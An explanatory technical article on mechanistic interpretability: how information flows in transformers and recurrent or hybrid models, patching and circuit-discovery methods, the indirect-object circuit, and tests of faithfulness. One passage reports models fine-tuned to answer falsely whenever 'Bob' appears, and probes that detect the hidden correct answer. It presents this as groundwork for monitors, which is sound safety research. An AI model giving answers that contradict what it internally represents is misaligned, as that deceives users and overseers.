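# Circuit analysis and causal interventions for safety in transformers and recurrent models

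## How transformers and recurrent models carry information

Circuit analysis studies which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to turn the numbers in a trained network back into something like an algorithm. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program. Circuit analysis matters for AI safety because developers and users keep discovering abilities and faults in language models long after training ends. Someone who could follow the internal computation might explain such a fault, or find it before it did harm. Researchers test a proposed explanation with causal interventions, in which they change a value inside the network while it runs and measure the effect on the output.

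Most of these methods were developed for the transformer, which *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) still calls the industry standard. Recurrent models instead carry information between words in a fixed-size memory that they update as they go. A method that relies on how transformers move information may need changes to work on that memory, or may not work on it at all.

### The transformer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

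What a layer does to a vector is add to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the vector at position $i$ goes through layer $l$ in two steps:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

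The running vector $x_i$, called the *residual stream* at that position, is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. No computation happens in the stream itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that information one layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different directions in it without disturbing one another.

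Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side, and each head computes

$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from each position $j$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from position $j$ and in what form it arrives at $i$. Researchers can therefore study where the information comes from separately from what it is.

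When a prompt introduces three friends and then has two of them give a necklace to somebody, a competent model continues with the third name. But the prompt's last token is "to", whose embedding contains nothing about these people, so attention has to bring the names in from earlier positions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. It computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The outputs of $g$ are the layer's neurons.

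After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, which Ferrando and colleagues write with one term per attention head, one per MLP layer and one for the original embedding. This breakdown is very useful for finding circuits, but it has limits. Normalization steps rescale the stream, so the terms add up exactly only if one treats that scale as a constant. A head may also affect the logit mainly through later layers that use its output, and its own term doesn't include that effect.

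While generating text, a transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. The cache grows with every token, and the total work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the text's length. This takes a lot of memory and compute, but the cache is useful to investigators because each past token has its own entry at every layer. They can alter the entry for one name without changing the others.

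### A memory of fixed size

Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context. A recurrent layer compresses the context into a *recurrent state*, a fixed number of values that it updates at each token and carries to the next. Within that layer, information from the distant past reaches later tokens only through this state.

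Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced, is the state-space model (SSM) that interpretability researchers have studied most. Its core update is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

$x_t$ is the value of one channel of the layer's internal vector at token $t$, and $h_t$ is the state, a list of $N$ numbers that the layer stores for that channel. The layer runs many such channels in parallel. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ sets how the new input is added to the state, and $C_t$ sets which mixture of the state is output. The term $D x_t$ carries the current input directly to the output, bypassing the state.

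Three of the four coefficients depend on the input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, spell out how. Writing $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the vector of all channels at token $t$, the layer first computes a positive step size for each channel and then derives the rest:

$$\Delta_t = \text{softplus}(w\cdot\mathbf{x}_t + b), \quad A_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \quad B_t = \Delta_t W_B\mathbf{x}_t, \quad C_t = W_C\mathbf{x}_t.$$

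Training fixes $A$ (always negative) and $D$, which don't change from token to token, so $A_t$ depends on the input only through $\Delta_t$. A large step $\Delta_t$ replaces most of the state with input from the current token, while a small one keeps most of the state and adds little from the token. With $A=-1$, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state and a step of 3 keeps about 5%. The formula for $B_t$ is the one in Mamba's released code. The original paper gives a slightly more complicated rule, and Lahoti and colleagues later showed that the code's version follows from Euler's rule, a standard approximation.

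Because $A_t$ does not depend on $h_{t-1}$, one can unroll the update. Starting from an empty state,

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} \left(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\right) B_s x_s.$$

The recurrence is called linear because every earlier token contributes a separate term, shrunk by the multipliers that came after it. This linearity allows training to process all tokens in parallel and lets researchers rewrite the layer as a form of attention. But it holds only within one layer, for a fixed sequence of inputs to that layer. If a researcher alters the state in layer 10, the inputs to layer 11 change, and so do layer 11's coefficients.

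A Mamba block wraps some further machinery around this update. It takes the residual stream at a position and projects it to a wider vector. A short convolution then mixes each channel with its own values at the three preceding positions, a nonlinear function follows, and the result enters the state-space update. Meanwhile a second projection of the same stream produces a gate, which multiplies the update's output channel by channel. A last projection brings the result back to the width of the stream, and the block adds it in. Mamba thus has a residual stream just as a transformer does, but no separate MLP layers, since the block does both jobs. It also has two routes between positions, and anyone who intervenes only on the recurrent state will miss what travels through the convolution. (Lahoti and colleagues found that their newer Mamba-3 can do without the short convolution.)

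The gate does a different job from the input-dependent coefficients, because it acts on each position separately and moves no information along the sequence. Gu and Dao compared the two on a copying task in which the tokens to remember are scattered at random among filler. A layer with fixed coefficients and no gate reached 18.3% accuracy. Placing that layer inside the gated Mamba block raised accuracy to 56.4%, while making the coefficients depend on the input gave 97.0% even without the gate.

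Several newer layers keep a matrix $S_t$ as their state and treat it as a store of associations between keys and values. The one that matters most in practice is Gated DeltaNet, whose update Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write as

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The number $\alpha_t$ decays the whole memory at once. The bracket removes some of what the memory holds under the current key $k_t$, and the last term stores the new value $v_t$ in its place. With $\alpha_t=1$, $\beta_t=1$ and a key of length one, the old entry disappears completely. Erasing before writing reduces interference. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) explains that a memory that only adds will eventually return fragments of unrelated values along with the right one. The update is still linear in the previous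 state, but it is harder to follow by eye than Mamba's because the bracket mixes the rows of the state, whereas each number in a Mamba state decays on its own.

### Nonlinear updates, and other things called recurrence

Older recurrent networks do not have this linear form. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard design before transformers, the update is

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1}), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

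where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1. At first sight the equation for $c_t$ resembles Mamba's. But the network computes each gate from $h_{t-1}$ as well as from $x_t$, for instance $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1})$. Change one early token and the gates at later tokens can change too, within the same layer. No tidy sum over past tokens exists, and training has to go through the sequence one step at a time.

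Lahoti and colleagues note, however, that many linear models fail at simple state tracking, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Multiplying the state by a number between 0 and 1 can only shrink what it holds, but this task needs a value that flips whenever a one appears. Mamba-2 did no better than guessing on synthetic arithmetic tasks of this kind. Mamba-3, which adds rotations to the state while staying linear, solved them almost perfectly.

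Mamba and Gated DeltaNet have *linear recurrence over tokens*, and LSTMs have *nonlinear recurrence over tokens*. "Recurrent" can also describe models whose repetition does not run along the text. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token, so its recurrence is over depth. A latent reasoning model may feed a hidden vector back in as its next input instead of a token. Both add to the computation that can run before the model produces anything readable, which researchers measure as *opaque serial depth*.

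A model is *fully recurrent* if earlier tokens can affect later ones only through a fixed-size carried memory, with no attention to past tokens. Gu and Dao apply the phrase to Mamba. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) uses nearly the same criterion. It requires constant memory during generation and leaves StripedHyena out of the study because that model contains attention blocks. Mamba is fully recurrent despite its short convolution, because that layer only has to carry three past inputs per channel. Looped transformers are not, because each pass through the repeated block includes attention over all earlier tokens, and the cache grows with the text.

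### Recurrent and hybrid models in use in 2026

Most large released models with recurrent layers are hybrids, which combine those layers with a smaller number of attention layers. The model card from Alibaba's Qwen team lists 32 layers for Qwen3.5-9B, in eight groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.5*, describes the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers too. That model came out in February 2026 and uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters in each forward pass, according to the release text quoted in Willison's *Qwen3.5* (2026). IBM's Granite-4.0-H has a larger share of recurrent layers. The versions examined in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) have four attention layers out of 40, and the rest are Mamba-2. The same paper also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and the Kimi team's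 Kimi Linear among the released hybrids. The fully recurrent models in the interpretability literature tend to be small research models, such as the 370-million-parameter Mamba that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso analysed, or the Mamba and RWKV models of 2.8 and 7 billion parameters that Paulo and colleagues steered. Findings about them may carry over to a hybrid's recurrent layers, but this needs to be tested, because the hybrid's attention layers can do some of what recurrent layers do in a fully recurrent model.

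### Circuits and interventions

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Researchers choose the components, which can be whole layers, single attention heads, neurons or learned features. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treat the network as a graph in which one layer's output feeds another's input through the residual stream, and look for the smallest part of the graph whose task score still meets a threshold set by the researcher.

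An *intervention* changes an internal value during a run and compares the output with an untouched run's output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. *Activation patching* copies a value from one run into another. If the two runs' prompts differ only in which friend is missing from the second sentence, and patching one vector changes the predicted name, that vector affects the choice of name.

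Information stays in the residual stream whether or not a later layer uses it, so a researcher who only observes activations can often find a property that plays no part in the answer. Paulo and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Mamba models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take the residual stream as input, on the Alice prompts alone. On the Bob prompts, the probes still recovered the correct answer well above chance, even though the model's output was false.

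This result is encouraging for safety because it suggests that a monitor could sometimes detect when a model's output contradicts its own activations. It doesn't show whether the model used the correct answer to produce the false one. The model may have computed the correct answer and then inverted it, or it may have produced the false answer by a separate path that didn't use the correct one. The probe would give the same reading in both cases. Distinguishing them would require changing the representation of the correct answer and checking whether the false answer also changes.

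Different interventions test different things, so their results need careful interpretation. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a short dictionary of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. When they removed the output of a particular block of three Gated DeltaNet layers, the model still got every answer right, even though the next attention layer almost stopped attending to the correct entry (its weight there fell from 0.83 to 0.06). Later attention layers made up for the loss. When they instead replaced the block's output at the final position with its output from a prompt that asked about a different word, the model gave that other word's partner in 99% of cases. Removing the network's first block cut accuracy to 1%, but transplanting its output at the final position never redirected the answer, because this block supplies the identity of the tokens, which the lookup needs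 whichever word the question is about.

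## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour in a transformer

Replacing one block's output, as Zeng and colleagues did in Qwen3.5-9B, tests a single part of a model. Finding a circuit takes many such tests. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that most early studies followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a number that measures it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then patch its parts one at a time and discard those that make no difference. They usually repeat this several times, with altered prompts or a finer division, before they are satisfied.

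### A narrow behaviour and paired prompts

The behaviour has to be narrow, because a broad ability such as answering questions probably draws on many circuits, which an experiment would not separate. A typical choice is the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, continues with "18" or a higher number. Researchers developed many circuit-finding methods on this model.

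Each "clean" prompt then gets a corrupted partner that has the same form but calls for a different answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". The experiment detects only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Here it detects those that carry the number of the subject but misses those that make a verb likely, because both prompts call for a verb.

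Some studies corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, which avoids having to find replacement words with the same number of tokens. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives evidence that noise disrupts more than the information under study. Zhang and Nanda used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The heads that copy the answer to the output normally put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean output of the heads that direct this attention. This brought back the model's whole preference for "Mary" when they had corrupted the prompt by swapping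 a name, but only about half of it when they had used noise. They recommend swapping words wherever a suitable replacement exists.

The results also depend on which word one swaps. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching single heads picked out at most one of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method picked out all three. They guess that replacing the second "John" with "Mary" traces the right name or its position, whereas changing the first two names and keeping their positions shows where the model handles the names themselves.

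Behaviours that matter for safety rarely come with ready-made pairs of contrasting examples. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuit that a small model, GPT-Neo-125M, uses to reproduce its training text word for word, which can expose private data. From about 16 million Wikipedia passages, they kept the 4,047 that the model continued perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the continuation diverged from the original, so that the choice of a single next token determined whether the model produced memorized or new text. In one of their two datasets, each pair has the same prompt, followed by either the memorized token or the token the model preferred. Their circuits contained at most 5% of the model's connections. Circuits that could start a memorized passage could also continue it,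 while others could only continue one.

### Measuring the effect

A basic patching experiment takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, and finally repeats the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its stored clean value. If the model now gives the right answer, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

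The usual measure is the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda put it on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean run:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and that patching a head raises the corrupted value to 2.0. The patch restores (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75% of the behaviour. The score is negative for a component that reduces the model's preference for the right answer. Scores for different components need not add up to 100%, because the components affect one another.

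The patch's measured effect would be different if we used the probability of the right answer instead. If the two names were the only possible answers, these logit differences would correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for the right name, and the patch would restore about 90% of the lost probability.

Probability has a worse fault because it cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted prompt left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. The logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name, but not choose between the two names.

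The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved from the clean run. Conmy and colleagues use it by default because it suits any task, including tasks with no obvious wrong answer to subtract, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

### What to put in a component's place

The coarsest useful division of GPT-2 small gives 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers to test. A researcher can also test each head separately at each token position, or test single neurons.

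The three-run experiment inserts clean values into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising inserts corrupted values into a clean run, and the two methods can give different results. If two heads do the same job, corrupting one changes little because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

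The simplest way to remove a component's contribution is to replace its output with zero. But later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt computation unrelated to the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results on the indirect-object task and used averages instead. An average removes whatever varies across a set of prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over sentences from the task itself would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of all of them.

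The remaining option is resampling, which takes the component's value from another actual prompt. Conmy and colleagues prefer it, following an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both push the network into states it doesn't reach in normal use. Resampling seems right for language models, but on tiny transformers that a compiler had built to run a known program, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm did poorly with resampled values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

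### From components to connections

A list of important heads doesn't show which head passes information to which. Since the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component $v$ is the sum of the outputs $z_u$ of all earlier components $u$, and each term in that sum is a connection. *Path patching* replaces a term in the input to $v$ and leaves the same output untouched everywhere else:

$$\text{input to } v = \sum_u \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

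Here $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the researcher keeps the connection and 0 if they corrupt it. This separates $u$'s direct effect on $v$ from its effect through other components.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections of this kind, far too many to test by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component it corrupts the incoming connections one at a time and measures how much further the output moves from the full model's, in KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold $\tau$, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search; otherwise the algorithm restores it. On the greater-than task ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

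ACDC tests each connection once, with a separate run of the model, so the compute it needs grows roughly quadratically with the number of components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, describe the growth as exponential, which overstates it, but ACDC is still too slow for large models.

Syed and colleagues replace the separate runs with an estimate called *attribution patching*. The gradient of the metric $L$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $L$ changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass computes this rate for every activation in the network. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

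$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{clean}} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies the formula to every connection and keeps those with the highest scores. The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly around the clean run, so its estimates can be wrong when the change is nonlinear. Suppose an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. Patching would lower the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the formula estimates no effect. If the metric is KL divergence, the formula estimates no effect for any connection, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched run and every gradient there is therefore zero.

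Hanna and colleagues deal with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, a technique called integrated gradients (IG). With $e$ and $e'$ for the embeddings of the two prompts, the score of a connection in EAP-IG is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

They use $m = 5$. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the embeddings, the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still off, but it is no longer zero and the connection can be detected.

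| Method | Cost on GPT-2 small | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 32,491 forward passes | Tests each connection on its own |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,000 forward passes | Depends on the threshold, the metric and sometimes the order of testing |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Uses the slope at a single point, which may be zero |
| EAP-IG | About five times the cost of EAP | Still an estimate, and sometimes misses connections that real patching finds |

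Both gradient methods estimate individual effects poorly. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP's scores and the effects of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). On two of three tasks, EAP still did better than ACDC at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues applied a stricter test on six tasks, corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survived, a quantity called faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG avoided that mistake. On the indirect-object task, though, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching soon passed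 0.8.

EAP-IG was better than EAP at ranking the few dozen most important connections, although its scores were not consistently closer to the true effects. This suggests using gradients to shortlist connections and real patching to check them. Syed and colleagues got better circuits this way, by running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys later methods. Some use gradient descent to learn which connections a model doesn't need. These usually give smaller circuits, but the result can depend on the random initialisation and the training settings. Other work extends EAP-IG from whole tasks to single prompts. This matters for ordinary user requests, which don't come in large sets of sentences with the same form.

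### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The field's standard example is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output.

Wang and colleagues began with the heads that directly affect the logits at the last token. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) strongly raised the logit difference. These *name mover heads* put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average. To test whether the heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and then the unembedding. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.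 Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues called these *negative name movers* and speculated that they keep the model from being overconfident.

Next they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) in layers 7 and 8. At the last token, these heads attend mostly to the second "John", and their output there makes the name movers attend less to "John".

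The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repeated name by two routes. In the first, *duplicate token heads* at the second "John" attend directly to the first one. In the second, *previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, and *induction heads* at the second "John" then attend to that word. Both routes mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences with altered positions, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept the position, the drop was less than 8% as large.

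The researchers then removed all three name mover heads at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight *backup name mover heads* took over. Backup heads make circuits hard to find, since a component can look irrelevant until another is removed.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With everything else replaced by averages, it keeps 87% of the logit difference, though it failed the hardest of the tests for missing parts. It also led to the prediction that, if the model depends on finding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When an extra sentence repeated "Mary", the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time instead of less than 1%, while an extra sentence that repeated "John" did no harm. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.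 The account leaves out the MLP layers, even though the model can no longer do the task when all of them after the first are removed.

Later researchers mostly used the circuit to test automated methods, and their results showed how much the circuit one finds depends on the method. The heads that ACDC recovered all belonged to the circuit, as did those that Zhang and Nanda detected with word swaps. But Zhang and Nanda missed many others, and the set they found changed with the metric and the corrupted word. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection. Syed and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand are imperfect, which makes matching them a doubtful goal. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness separately from overlap, because EAP's circuits overlapped well with those found by hand but often failed to reproduce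 the behaviour.

### Learned features in place of heads

Even a correct list of heads is a coarse explanation. An MLP layer may do hundreds of unrelated things, and a single neuron often responds to several topics. Many researchers explain this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it must overlap them.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

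$$f = g\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and $f_i$ is its strength. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing $x$ accurately while leaving almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers can then try to name a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. The features replace heads and layers as the components of the circuit, and researchers can patch them or estimate their effects with gradients as before.

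An SAE breaks a vector into features but doesn't show how the model computed it. This is a problem at the MLP layers, where a nonlinear function connects the input features to the output features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge et al., 2024) addresses this by treating the nonlinear part as a fixed multiplier for each input, which makes the rest of the layer linear. A *transcoder* instead replaces the layer, using a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through ten layers can then be a single feature instead of ten near-copies.

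### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used CLTs to draw what they call attribution graphs. They build a replacement model in which CLT features do the work of the MLP layers, while the attention layers and the residual stream remain those of the original. For a single prompt, the graph's main nodes are the features active at each token position. An arrow from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has a weight that Barez and colleagues give as, in slightly simpler notation,

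$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s\, r_t^{\top} J_\ell\, w_{s,\ell}.$$

The source feature $s$ has strength $z_s$ and writes the vector $w_{s,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. The target feature $t$ reads the direction $r_t$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry a change from where $s$ writes to where $t$ reads. The weight is therefore the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$, summed over all the layers where $s$ writes.

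Such a weight is meaningful only if the path between the two features is linear, and attention isn't linear. A head's attention pattern comes from multiplying queries by keys and then normalizing the results, so a feature's effect on the pattern depends on which other features are present. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fix the attention patterns, and the scaling factors in the normalization layers, at the values they had on the prompt. Within the replacement model, each feature's input is then a sum of separate contributions.

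The graph therefore shows what information the heads moved but not why they attended where they did. For some behaviours, this omits the most interesting part. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention patterns can show "Mary" passing through the name movers to the output, but not how "John" was ruled out, because that step is already built into the fixed patterns.

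He et al. had earlier shown a partial remedy in a transformer of 1.2 million parameters trained on the board game Othello. Before normalization, the attention score between two positions is a product of a query and a key. If each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, so one can list the pairs that made a head attend to a given position. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features, and normalization still makes every score depend on all the others.

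Attribution graphs also take a lot of work to prepare and a long time to read. Someone has to train a CLT for the model before drawing any graph. The CLT only approximates the MLP layers, so part of the real mechanism may be missing from the graph. Each graph describes one prompt, and it can have so many nodes and arrows that, according to Barez and colleagues, people need to prune or cluster it before they can understand it.

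### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether learned features are necessary. Neurons had seemed to perform poorly in earlier comparisons, but these used the MLP layer's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, before the mixing. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.

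They closed the remaining gap to SAEs with a better estimate of each neuron's effect, called RelP. Like an attribution graph, it freezes the nonlinear parts of the network at their values on the prompt, including the attention patterns. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals, so that the total effect stays the same from layer to layer and none of it counts twice. The score is then the change in the neuron's activation times the gradient in this simplified network:

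$$\text{RelP}_v = \left(v(x) - v(x')\right)\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

Arora and colleagues need only one backward pass, whereas their integrated-gradients baseline took ten. They use the frozen network only for scoring and test the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost fully, comparable to the SAE circuits. Choosing the connections between neurons was harder. Reaching just over 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections, too many for a person to read.

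They also repeated a case that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with CLTs in 2025. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can answer "Austin" by first working out "Texas", or it may have memorized the pair. Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons for this question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They hand-picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". This selection makes the circuit look tidier than it is. They also changed the strength of each group, and for five of the six, the model's top answer changed in a way that fitted the label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

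This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step, and it required no SAE or CLT training. The main comparison covers only one grammatical task and one family of SAEs, so it doesn't show that learned features are useless. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not report results for the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features, so it is unclear how much the CLTs improved the graphs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that computation is similarly sparse in the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger and newer model. RelP still freezes the attention patterns, so switching from features to neurons doesn't explain why a head attends where it does.

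## Checking that a circuit explanation is true

A circuit is a hypothesis about the model, whether its parts are heads, features or neurons. A search algorithm returns a set of connections even if the model doesn't rely on them, and people can usually think of an explanation that fits. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their indirect-object circuit against three criteria, which researchers still use.

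### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average score on the task, such as its logit difference. Let $F(C)$ be the score when only the circuit $C$ works normally and an ablation removes everything else. The circuit is *faithful* if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. It is *complete* if the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage. This means that for every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the gap

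$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. And it is *minimal* if every component matters: for each component $v$, there is some set $K$ of the others such that removing $v$ after $K$ changes the circuit's score considerably.

Suppose a model has two identical heads, A and B, and a later layer needs only one of them. The logit difference is 3 with either head or both, and 0 with neither. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful because it scores 3, as the full model does. But it is incomplete, because removing A lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the full model without A still scores 3 because it has B.

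The circuit {A, B} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, although removing A makes no difference until B is removed too. If we add a head D that does nothing, the circuit {A, B, D} is still faithful and complete, but it is no longer minimal because removing D never makes a difference.

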